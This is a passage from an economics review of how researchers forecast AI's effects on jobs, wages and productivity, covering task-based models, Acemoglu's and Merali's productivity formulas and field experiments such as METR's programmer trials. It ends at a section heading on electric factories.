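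To forecast the effect of AI over the next decade, Schmidt and colleagues kept the model and changed the tasks that machines take over. They assumed AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. They counted tasks that take one to five years to learn as half exposed to AI and longer ones as not exposed, although in some fields the best AI systems can already do tasks that take more than five years to learn. They also assumed the price of AI falls by 14 percent a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015.

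The model then predicts that demand for the most educated occupations will fall by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated. Relative to middle-paid manual jobs, demand falls by 0.59 percent a year for managers and 0.85 percent for clerks and technicians. Relative demand is also predicted to fall for occupations that employ many women, which surprised the economist Michèle Tertilt, since teaching and nursing seem hard to automate. Papanikolaou answered that the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative work.

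With a different published list of the tasks that language models can affect, the fall for educated occupations is nearly twice as large, at 1.21 percent a year. The choice of list changes the size of the estimate but not its sign.

The forecast reverses a century-long trend towards educated work while holding the model's parameters constant, so the whole reversal comes from the choice of tasks. This illustrates how researchers can use a task-based model to apply past evidence to a new technology, provided that the parameters do stay constant.

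The most important one is the elasticity of substitution between machines and people within a task. The team inferred a value of 4.63 from the ratio of the coefficient on mean exposure to the square root of the coefficient on concentration. This ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how fast technology was improving. But the two coefficients come from regressions that pool all tasks since 1910, and manual tasks accounted for most of the exposure in that period. The forecast applies the result to cognitive tasks, so it assumes that the elasticity is the same for software that reviews an invoice as for a machine that lifts a crate. The paper's own results for cognitive tasks show that this was not true before 1960.

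The ratio calculated from each period's coefficients also rose, from about 0.32 for 1910–1970 to 0.60 for 1960–2020. A higher ratio implies a higher elasticity, so at face value the earlier data suggest a value below 4.63 and the later data a value above it. But the later coefficient on concentration is so imprecise that it barely constrains the elasticity. If Patterson is right that part of this coefficient reflects core tasks that machines did not take over, the true elasticity would be higher than 4.63, and AI would displace more people than the forecast implies.

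### How much depends on the elasticity

The direct effect of exposure changes sign when the elasticity within tasks falls to 1.34, the value the paper uses for substitution between occupations. The table shows results from the model's approximate formula for two hypothetical occupations with equal mean exposure over ten years, using the paper's other parameters and holding industry and economy-wide demand constant. In the first occupation, the price of machines falls by 53 percent in every task. In the second, it falls by 14 percent a year, or 78 percent in total, in half the tasks and stays the same in the rest.

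| Elasticity within tasks | Exposure spread evenly | Exposure in half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.63 | −13% | −7% |
| 3 | −8% | −5% |
| 2 | −4% | −2% |
| 1.34 | 0% | +1% |
| 1 | +3% | +3% |

With an elasticity below 1.34, exposed occupations would gain, and AI would tend to raise demand for educated work instead of lowering it. In the model, an elasticity this low would explain the positive coefficient on cognitive tasks before 1960. The evidence since then makes such a low value less likely for AI, but values of 2 or 3 are harder to rule out. Those values would shrink the predicted losses by a third to two-thirds when exposure is spread evenly.

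Oberfield and Raval's elasticity for American manufacturing is well below 1.34. It can't settle the question, though, because it also reflects substitution between tasks and between factories. With their elasticity, this model would predict that automation helps the people most exposed to it.

The price assumption is just as open to doubt. The 14 percent annual fall reflects the computer industry in a particular period, and no economic theory requires AI prices to fall at the same rate. If they fell by 30 percent a year instead, the direct effect in the formula would be about 2.4 times as large. Checking the assumption against AI prices would require data on the full cost of completing a task to a given standard, including setting up the system and checking its output. The posted price of a language model's output covers only part of that cost.

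A steady decline in price may also be the wrong description of AI. At the start of the model, machines already contribute to every task and account for 40 percent of its cost. For many cognitive tasks, however, the price of using a machine was prohibitive until AI made it fall suddenly, and the computer series contains no comparable fall.

The remaining inputs also come from the past. They include how readily workers change occupations and how often new patents lead to new products. The forecast leaves out new tasks. Schmidt said a model could include them, but that it is hard to measure when they appear and who does them.

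Kerr doubted that any list of tasks could anticipate the largest effects. In the mid-2000s, someone might have predicted that smartphones would be used for payments and navigation, but hardly that ride-sharing would become their largest effect on the workforce. He also noted that the worst threat to coal miners comes from solar power and batteries, which don't perform any of a miner's tasks. His most direct challenge is that the forecast favours manual occupations because it treats AI as purely cognitive, while firms are investing heavily in robots that combine AI with physical skills. If they succeed, Kerr wrote, "all bets are off" about which occupations face the greatest threat. This last objection seems right, and it affects the forecast's best-known result more than its method, since the team could add the new manual tasks to the list.

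### AI inside firms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism on AI, using data on publicly traded American firms, mainly from 2014 to 2023. They searched online résumés for employees who built AI applications and extracted about a million descriptions of what the applications did, such as forecasting fraud or setting prices. They then matched these to the tasks of other employees at the same firm. The test uses new data but isn't independent, because three of the four authors also wrote the patent study and both papers use the same model.

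The more closely a firm's AI applications resembled a task, the less often the related skills later appeared in its job advertisements. An increase of one standard deviation in a task's exposure to AI lowered demand for those skills by about 2 percent over five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation at the same firm. This is direct evidence that AI replaced people in cognitive tasks, an assumption the forecast from patents depends on.

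Hampole and colleagues used the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited to separate the effect of AI from the effects of whatever else led the firm to adopt it. Firms with ties to universities that began producing many AI specialists could adopt AI more cheaply. They estimate that one standard deviation more mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, and one standard deviation more concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. Both effects have the same sign as in the patent record, and concentration again offsets about half of the loss from mean exposure.

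The net effects were much smaller. Within firms, employment in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the lowest-paid occupations. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed many people in exposed jobs. With this growth included, the most exposed high-paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment, whereas the patent-based forecast was for managers and professionals to lose ground. Food preparation jobs lost share, even though AI hardly affected their tasks, because their employers rarely adopted it.

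Almost all of this happened before firms used generative AI, which can write text and software. The AI in the study mostly made predictions from business data, and specialists built it inside large firms. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI. The displacement of exposed tasks is the finding most likely to carry over. The growth of adopting firms is less likely to carry over, because some of it probably came at the expense of firms without AI.

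## Projections for AI that reuse past parameters

Schmidt and colleagues needed a full model of the labour market to turn past estimates into a forecast. A simpler and better-known projection, from Acemoglu's (2025) *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies four numbers. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, roughly what the economy normally gains in one year. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used almost the same formula and got about 20 percent.

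### Acemoglu's four numbers

The formula is:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu put the share of tasks exposed to AI at 19.9 percent. The figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The estimate reflects what the technology of early 2023 seemed able to do.

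AI also has to cost less than the person it replaces. Acemoglu assumed that it would for 23 percent of exposed tasks, a figure from *Beyond AI Exposure* by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). That paper studied computer vision, which recognizes objects in images and can check goods for defects. Employers had to pay to build and train these systems, so it was often cheaper for a small firm to keep its staff. A language model rented by the month has a much lower fixed cost, so there is little reason to expect the same percentage.

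AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on the remaining tasks, an average from early experiments with call-centre staff and professional writers. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of exposed tasks. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.70 percent, close to the published 0.66 percent, which a labour share of 53 percent would reproduce. Acemoglu also gives a lower estimate of 0.53 percent, because the experiments mostly covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

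A critique titled *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that the paper claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important ones. The formula has no term for new products or for AI's contribution to research, so the 0.66 percent forecast covers only the gain from doing existing work more cheaply. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the forecast more broadly, listing it among the estimates that inform its parameter for AI's effect on productivity growth. An estimate of what image recognition cost a few years ago therefore indirectly informs a climate projection.

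The productivity figure doesn't determine what happens to wages either, because the same gain can come with lower or higher wages. If machines take over 4.6 percent of people's work (23 percent of 19.9 percent), the task model with a unit elasticity implies that wages fall by about 4 percent when capital is fixed and rise by about 1.2 percent when firms can buy as much capital as they want. If AI only helps people do the same tasks faster, wages rise by about 0.7 percent even with fixed capital.

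### Updating one input at a time

The table replaces each of the first three numbers with a newer or broader one and leaves the others alone.

| Input changed | Original value | New value | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 45% | 1.2% |
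| All three | | | 12.8% |

The 50 percent exposure figure comes from a broader definition that Eloundou and colleagues also used. They estimated that language models alone could greatly speed up about 15 percent of tasks, but that software built around the models would raise this to between 47 and 56 percent. AI agents now routinely use such software, so the broader definition fits 2026 better. The comparison is approximate because this definition counts tasks without weighting them by wages.

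The 45 percent time saving comes from Merali's experiment, in which consultants, data analysts and managers with access to AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute. Someone who produces 81 percent more per minute needs 45 percent less time for each task. The estimate may be too low for current systems, because participants had a text chatbot with few tools, and too high for whole jobs, because the tasks took no more than about an hour.

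The share of tasks that are profitable to automate matters most and has the weakest evidence. Merali assumes it is 100 percent because running a model costs very little compared with professional wages. But firms also have to connect the model to their data, check its output and change how people work. Rapid adoption suggests 23 percent is too low. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that generative AI reached majority adoption within three years of its release. That figure measures use, though, and many people use AI for tasks that their employers couldn't profitably automate.

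Labour's share of costs matters least. Even if labour accounted for the entire cost of the exposed tasks, the original projection would rise only to 1.2 percent.

Merali reached 20 percent by keeping the original exposure and labour share, dropping the 23 percent, and assuming that AI keeps improving. In the experiment, each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Continuing this for five years raises the gain in output per hour from 81 to 175 percent:

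0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 = 19.9 percent

The five years are meant to represent the average of the decade. But a ten-year projection should use the models available in the tenth year, when the same trend implies a gain of over 300 percent. More seriously, Acemoglu's formula uses the percentage of cost saved. Producing 175 percent more per hour cuts the labour cost of each task by 64 percent, and putting 64 percent into the formula gives only 7.2 percent. The two measures of the gain are nearly equal for small improvements, but they differ here because the improvement is large. The rule behind the formula also becomes unreliable for large improvements.

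### Hulten's theorem and large changes

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds that if one part of an efficient economy becomes slightly more productive, total productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's weight in the economy. A task's weight is its share of total costs. Firms in an efficient economy have already put workers and machines where they add the most value, so moving a few of them in response to a small improvement adds almost nothing. The forecaster therefore doesn't need an elasticity of substitution.

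After a large improvement, the weights themselves change. If AI makes drafting very cheap and firms can use extra drafts in place of other work, they will spend more of their budget on drafting, and the gain will exceed the formula's prediction. If each draft still needs a client meeting, drafting becomes a small part of total cost and further improvements hardly matter. When the elasticity between tasks (σ) is constant, the exact gain is:

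productivity gain = [ (1 − s) + s × g^(σ − 1) ]^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1

Here s is the affected labour's share of total costs, and g is that labour's new output per hour divided by the old. When σ is 1, the gain is g^s − 1. The table shows the results for both projections.

| Elasticity between tasks | Acemoglu's inputs (s = 2.6%, g = 1.37) | Merali's inputs (s = 11.3%, g = 2.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 7.8% |
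| 0.5 | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 19.9% |

Hulten's theorem is a reasonable shortcut with Acemoglu's inputs because the elasticity hardly affects the result, but with Merali's inputs the result varies by 12 percentage points depending on the elasticity. Merali's published figure of 20 percent is exactly right if the elasticity is 2, but the paper does not argue for that value.

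A low elasticity also limits the gain. If it is 0.5 and AI makes all of the affected labour free, output rises by 27 percent at most, because people still have to do everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which this kind of bottleneck slows growth even though AI can automate both production and research. The review also mentions another 2026 model in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

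### Wages in a model of AI and ageing

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* takes a different approach and asks what AI does to wages in a model of the whole economy, including households' saving and fertility. Its conclusion that AI raises wages at plausible elasticities comes from the production function:

Y = K^α × [ H^ρ + (φa)^ρ ]^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Output (Y) depends on ordinary capital (K), hours of work (H), and AI capital (a) with productivity φ. The elasticity σ now refers to substitution between labour and AI. Ordinary capital receives a share α of costs, which the paper sets at 0.33. If hours and ordinary capital stay the same, 1 percent more AI capital changes the wage by:

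(1 − α) × s_a − ρ × s_a percent

where s_a is AI's share of what firms spend on labour and AI together. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Wages rise if ρ is below 0.67, which means that σ is below 3.03. The paper sets σ at 2 and s_a at about 0.21, so 10 percent more AI capital raises output by 1.4 percent and wages by 0.35 percent. Labour's share of income falls by 1.0 percent. In this model, AI lowers labour's share whenever σ exceeds 1.

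The paper calls an elasticity above 3 empirically implausible. It acknowledges that direct estimates of substitution between labour and AI are scarce and relies on estimates for older capital, which range from about 0.4 to 1.3. As the task models showed, such estimates provide little evidence about machines that take over new tasks. The paper also treats AI as a separate kind of capital from the machines those estimates cover, which makes applying them to AI harder to justify.

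Schmidt and colleagues inferred an elasticity of 4.63 from patents. This is above the threshold, but it measures substitution within a task, and most of their data concern manual work. Other models of automation treat machines and people as perfect substitutes, which makes the elasticity infinite.

The threshold depends on old estimates too. The value of 3.03 assumes an elasticity of 1 between ordinary capital and the combination of labour and AI. In a more general version of the model, the threshold is:

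elasticity between ordinary capital and the combination ÷ ordinary capital's share of costs

Oberfield and Raval's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 seem more relevant to this elasticity than to the one between labour and AI. They would lower the threshold to between 1.5 and 2.1. At the midpoint of 1.8, the paper's own value of 2 for the elasticity between labour and AI implies that AI lowers wages. If that elasticity is also about 0.6, wages still rise. Old estimates can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which of the model's elasticities a forecaster applies them to.

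The sizes of the projected effects are less reliable than their signs, because AI capital accounts for about 14 percent of costs in the model. American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025, or about 1 percent of GDP. The paper cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the quality-adjusted output of American AI grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. If AI capital in the model grew that fast for one year, with hours worked and ordinary capital unchanged, total output would more than double. Actual output grew nowhere near that much, so the model greatly overstates AI's current weight in the economy.

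### Models in which AI can do all work

Some economists assume that AI will eventually be able to do everything people do at work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and let machines handle ever more complex ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because the available capital then has to cover many more tasks.

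Past data can't show which of these cases applies, because they cover tasks that machines have already automated, and the result depends on how many harder tasks remain. Korinek and Suh therefore compare scenarios, including one in which AI can do all tasks within 20 years and another in which it takes five.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, largely replaces historical estimates with the assumptions that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes work that is essential for continued growth, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. Computers eventually take part in all of the essential work, because an economy can't keep growing if an essential input stays fixed. Some of the supplementary work may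 still be done only by people.

In the long run, a worker can earn at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose, for example, that replicating an auditor takes computing power worth $30 an hour. An auditor can then never earn more than that, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power grows faster than the population. Elasticities of substitution affect the path to this outcome but can't prevent it.

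Restrepo still finds that total wages end up higher than before AI. He argues that if they were lower, workers could do better by producing as they used to in an area without AI. This holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land or energy, they have to compete with the AI economy for them, and their wages could fall. Korinek and Suh also find that such scarce resources can make the fall in wages worse.

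Restrepo's model still relies on one historical trend, because he justifies its assumption of unlimited growth in computing power by past growth. He reports that the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 according to a 2023 estimate. He puts the equivalent for one person at between 10^15 and 10^18, so the total for 4 billion workers is between 4,000 and 4 million times what computers could do in 2023. When computers match that total, the ceiling on labour's share falls to one-half. This would take 32 to 59 years at the 1980 to 2007 pace. It would take 9 to 17 years if computing power grew by 140 percent a year, the rate at which Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing has recently risen. The choice of past trend therefore determines whether computers catch up during the careers of people working today.

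Rising wages in an occupation are not evidence that it is safe from automation, because wages can rise while tasks are being automated. How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the process. If the limit is the quality of algorithms, a group's wages can jump up or down as its tasks are automated. The last jump is always a fall, because until then those workers were scarce and earned a premium for work that machines couldn't do.

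### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

One famous projection is old enough to check. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used an algorithm to extend these labels to 702 occupations, based on nine characteristics such as the originality, negotiation and finger dexterity each job requires. They classed an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70 percent.

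Frey and Osborne estimated what computers would be able to do and explicitly declined to predict how many jobs would disappear. Many readers still took their estimate as a forecast of job losses. As a forecast, it has been wrong so far, since US payroll employment rose from about 136 million in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025.

Part of the error was misjudging what AI would be able to do. Frey and Osborne gave lawyers and writers an automation risk of about 4 percent because they thought creative and social intelligence would be hard to automate. They gave restaurant cooks 96 percent and heavy-truck drivers 79 percent. AI now writes well and can draft contracts, while people still do most of the cooking and driving. The figures Furman cited on low-paid work came from sorting these probabilities by wage, so they contain the same error.

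For cashiers, whose risk was 97 percent, the missing step was adoption rather than capability. Shops already had self-checkout machines in 2013, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted about 3.3 million cashiers in 2023, almost as many as a decade earlier. Accountants and auditors, whose risk was 94 percent, are closer to an example of adjustment. Software took over more of their calculations, but their number grew from about 1.2 million to 1.4 million over the same decade.

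Classifying each occupation as either wholly automatable or not also inflated the total. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used survey data on the tasks individual workers reported doing and put only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also dealt with customers or solved problems, which the occupation's description understated.

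Errors about what the technology could do mainly changed which jobs looked vulnerable. Adoption and adjustment, which Frey and Osborne had left out, explain more of the gap between their estimate of 47 percent of jobs at risk and a workforce that kept growing. In Acemoglu's formula, the 47 percent would be only the first of four numbers. With the other three unchanged, it implies a productivity gain of 1.7 percent over ten years. But anyone who dismisses high exposure to AI because the 47 percent didn't turn into job losses is assuming that firms will again be slow to adopt the technology and that displaced workers will again have other tasks to move to.

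## Controlled experiments with AI at work

Acemoglu took the 27 percent labour saving in his projection from experiments in which some people worked with AI and others did the same work without it. Such experiments measure the effects of AI directly, so researchers don't have to assume that a language model affects an office the way a robot affects a car plant. When researchers decide at random who gets the tool, they can also rule out that better workers took it up first.

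The estimate still has an invariance problem, because it describes AI's effects under the conditions of the trial. For a few weeks or months, participants keep their jobs, the firm keeps its staff and its division of work, customers pay the same prices, and everyone uses roughly the same generation of models. Anyone forecasting employment in 2030 has to allow for changes in all of these. Researchers have some evidence about the effect of newer models, because they have repeated similar trials with them, but much less about the other changes.

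### Support agents and writers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company introduced a tool, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested replies agents could use, edit or ignore.

This was a staggered rollout, not a randomized experiment. Two trainers ran all the onboarding sessions and the company had a limited budget for the tool, so agents on the same team started using it in different months, mostly between fall 2020 and early 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's performance with the change among agents who did not have the tool at the time. Managers chose who went first, and those agents were already somewhat faster than the ones who never got access. Ignoring differences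 between individual agents gives an estimated 24 percent rise in problems resolved per hour, while following the same agents over time gives 15 percent.

Agents who resolve 15 percent more problems per hour spend about 13 percent less labour on each one. The chats got only 8.5 percent shorter, but agents also handled more of them at once. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more problems per hour. The most skilled agents barely got faster, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

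Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs*, 2023). The people with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced work of 18 percent higher quality. In MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy acknowledged that the time savings would be smaller in real jobs, where people also have to check facts and write prompts.

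Firms have long since replaced the AI models behind both estimates. The pattern across experience levels has held up better than the size of the gain, since weaker or newer workers also gained most in several later trials. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with an AI assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, again found signs that such tools can disrupt the work of top performers.

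*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, which randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms access to an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80 percent of workers with access who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. But Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the quantity or mix of tasks that people did. This is unsurprising if one worker can't take on different duties while managers and colleagues carry on as before. Because the experiment held jobs fixed, it is weak evidence about a firm that gives AI to everyone and redesigns its jobs.

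### Programmers who won't work without AI

Early trials with coding assistants found large time savings. In Peng and colleagues' *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, took 56 percent less time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial inside a company, found that AI cut the time spent on an assigned task by 21 percent. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues objected that artificial tasks are a poor guide to real work. A basic web server, for example, is unlike most software development and probably resembles code in the model's training data.

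Becker and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested AI on real work. They recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source software projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor that fewer than half of them had tried before, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same people.

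METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026):

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

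The estimate for people from the original group changed sign within a year. Better models probably explain part of this, but both of the later confidence intervals include zero, and the people and tasks in the trial had also changed. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

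Withholding tasks can distort the result considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 60 percent on the other three. The true average saving is 25 percent, but if she withholds those three, the trial measures 10 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates the overall saving in METR's data at 6 percent, or about 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups. The first trial may have had some of the same bias, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

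So expectations affect the measurement as well as the behaviour a forecaster wants to predict, because the developers who expected most from AI were the most likely to stay out of the experiment. As AI improves, it will be harder to find people who will work without it.

One solution is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. An estimate made with the older model would therefore have been badly out of date on this task. But this design can't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

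Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but the first trial showed that people's estimates of how AI affects their work can be very wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew that estimates in the earlier trial had differed from the measured results, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

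### Agents that complete whole assignments

In most of these trials, AI helped a person do a task. AI agents can carry out a whole assignment, which is closer to what economists mean by automation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba over 17 days in August 2024. The treated workers supervised an agent that handled standardized requests from start to finish, and they dealt with all other chats themselves.

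The average chat got 3.2 percent shorter. The effect was small mainly because only about 6 percent of chats were simple enough for the AI agent. Those chats got 16.8 percent shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The agent completed 35 percent of its chats without human help, in about a third of the time people took on similar chats. But when the monitoring software detected a frustrated customer and called in a worker, the chat took 41 percent longer than a comparable chat handled entirely by a person.

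Multiplying the 3.2 percent by Alibaba's 38,000 service workers would be a misuse of the figure. Workers handled about three chats at once, so the length of a chat is a poor measure of the labour in it. Alibaba also paid workers for each chat whether or not the agent had handled it, so the trial can't show what Alibaba would pay them once agents could work mostly alone. Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended, which left no control group for measuring longer-term effects.

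The most recent large study of programmers wasn't randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the first four months of 2026, when many of them began using agents that edit files and run commands. They estimate that adopters completed about 24 percent more pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) than they otherwise would have. That is close to the 26 percent average gain in output from earlier field experiments reported in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), but those experiments measured the effect of simple assistants, while the Microsoft study measured the effect of adding agents for engineers who already had assistants.

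Agents cannot yet replace an employee in some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff. For these jobs, forecasters still need to know how much time people spend directing and correcting the agent.

### From time saved to labour demand

Getting from even a perfect estimate of the time saved on a task to an effect on employment takes several steps, and the first is to estimate the effect on the whole job. METR (2026) estimates AI's effect on a researcher's total output with the same kind of formula that showed how Merali's projection depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and AI makes her three times as fast at it. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, her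 output rises by 50 percent. It rises by 73 percent if the elasticity is 1, and by 100 percent if the elasticity is 2.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured how AI coding tools affect a firm's output rather than one person's, using the different dates at which 718 firms adopted the tools. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. But finished work, measured by tasks completed and put into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The extra code slowed down reviewers, who sent more of it back for changes.

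Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. Their estimate for agents rules out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total staff. For engineers, the group most affected, it rules out only falls of more than 13.8 percent, so a substantial loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

If the gains do reach finished output, their effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes demand for the product among the conditions that determine whether higher productivity reduces employment. Suppose that AI saves 15 percent of the time needed to produce something, that wages stay the same, that AI itself costs nothing, and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving through a lower price. If ε is the price elasticity of demand, then:

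new hours ÷ old hours = 0.85 × (new price ÷ old price)^(−ε)

When labour is the only cost, the price falls by 15 percent. When labour is 60 percent of costs, it falls by 9 percent.

| Price elasticity of demand | Hours worked if labour is the only cost | Hours worked if labour is 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.8% | −10.9% |
| 1 | 0% | −6.6% |
| 2 | +17.6% | +2.6% |

The same time saving can therefore lower or raise the demand for labour. An elasticity of 1 keeps employment from falling only if labour is the firm's only cost. If labour is 60 percent of costs, the elasticity has to be about 1.7. If the firm keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting its price, hours fall by 15 percent whatever the elasticity.

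Customer support probably belongs near the top of the table, because people don't have many more software problems when support gets cheaper. Demand for software may be more elastic, since firms would commission many more programs at a lower price. Demand is also more elastic for a single firm than for its industry, so the first firms to adopt AI could gain jobs even if the industry loses them.

This step brings back the problem that experiments were meant to avoid, because economists estimate demand elasticities from past price changes. By Marschak's reasoning about the sales tax, an old elasticity should still hold for a 15 percent cut in the price of a familiar service. It is a much weaker guide if AI cuts the price by 90 percent or changes what people are buying.

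### Hiring

Most of these experiments compare people who already have jobs. If AI leads the employer to hire fewer people, comparing workers with and without the tool won't show it. This is the missing intercept again, inside a single firm. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could not observe wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. They thought the company might hire more novices because the tool made them more productive, or look for a more powerful system to replace them. The 30 percent productivity gain for novices would not have led anyone to expect the relative fall in young people's employment that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* found.

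Hiring can fall sharply without any layoffs. According to industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year. A centre with 100 agents therefore has to hire about 60 people a year to stay that size. If AI cuts the labour needed by 13 percent and the number of customer problems stays the same, the centre can shrink to 87 agents over a year by hiring only about 43 people, a drop of more than a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that fewer new agents quit once they had the AI tool, which would reduce openings further.

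Short trials also miss how AI changes what beginners learn, which affects whether they are worth hiring. Support workers seem to have learned from their AI tool's suggestions, because during outages they remained more productive than they had been before they got it. Coding agents may have the opposite effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), novices who used agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. A firm that needs experienced engineers in ten years might respond very differently to these two results.

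Direct evidence on hiring has to come from observational data. For example, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) links exposure to AI agents with slower growth in job postings, mainly for non-senior jobs. An experiment on hiring would have to assign AI at random to whole firms and keep the other firms from using it for several years. This would probably be hard to do, since METR struggled to find programmers who would give up AI for half of their tasks.

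## How firms and workers reorganize around AI and act on expectations

Experiments with AI hold jobs and staffing fixed. Over a few years, firms can change both, and they can also act on what they expect the next generation of AI to do. Reorganization changes how a firm produces things, while acting on expectations is the mechanism Lucas described. Either can make an old estimate fail, but expectations can do so much sooner, because a firm can cancel next year's graduate intake right away, while rebuilding its work around a new machine may take ten years.

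### What took electric factories so long

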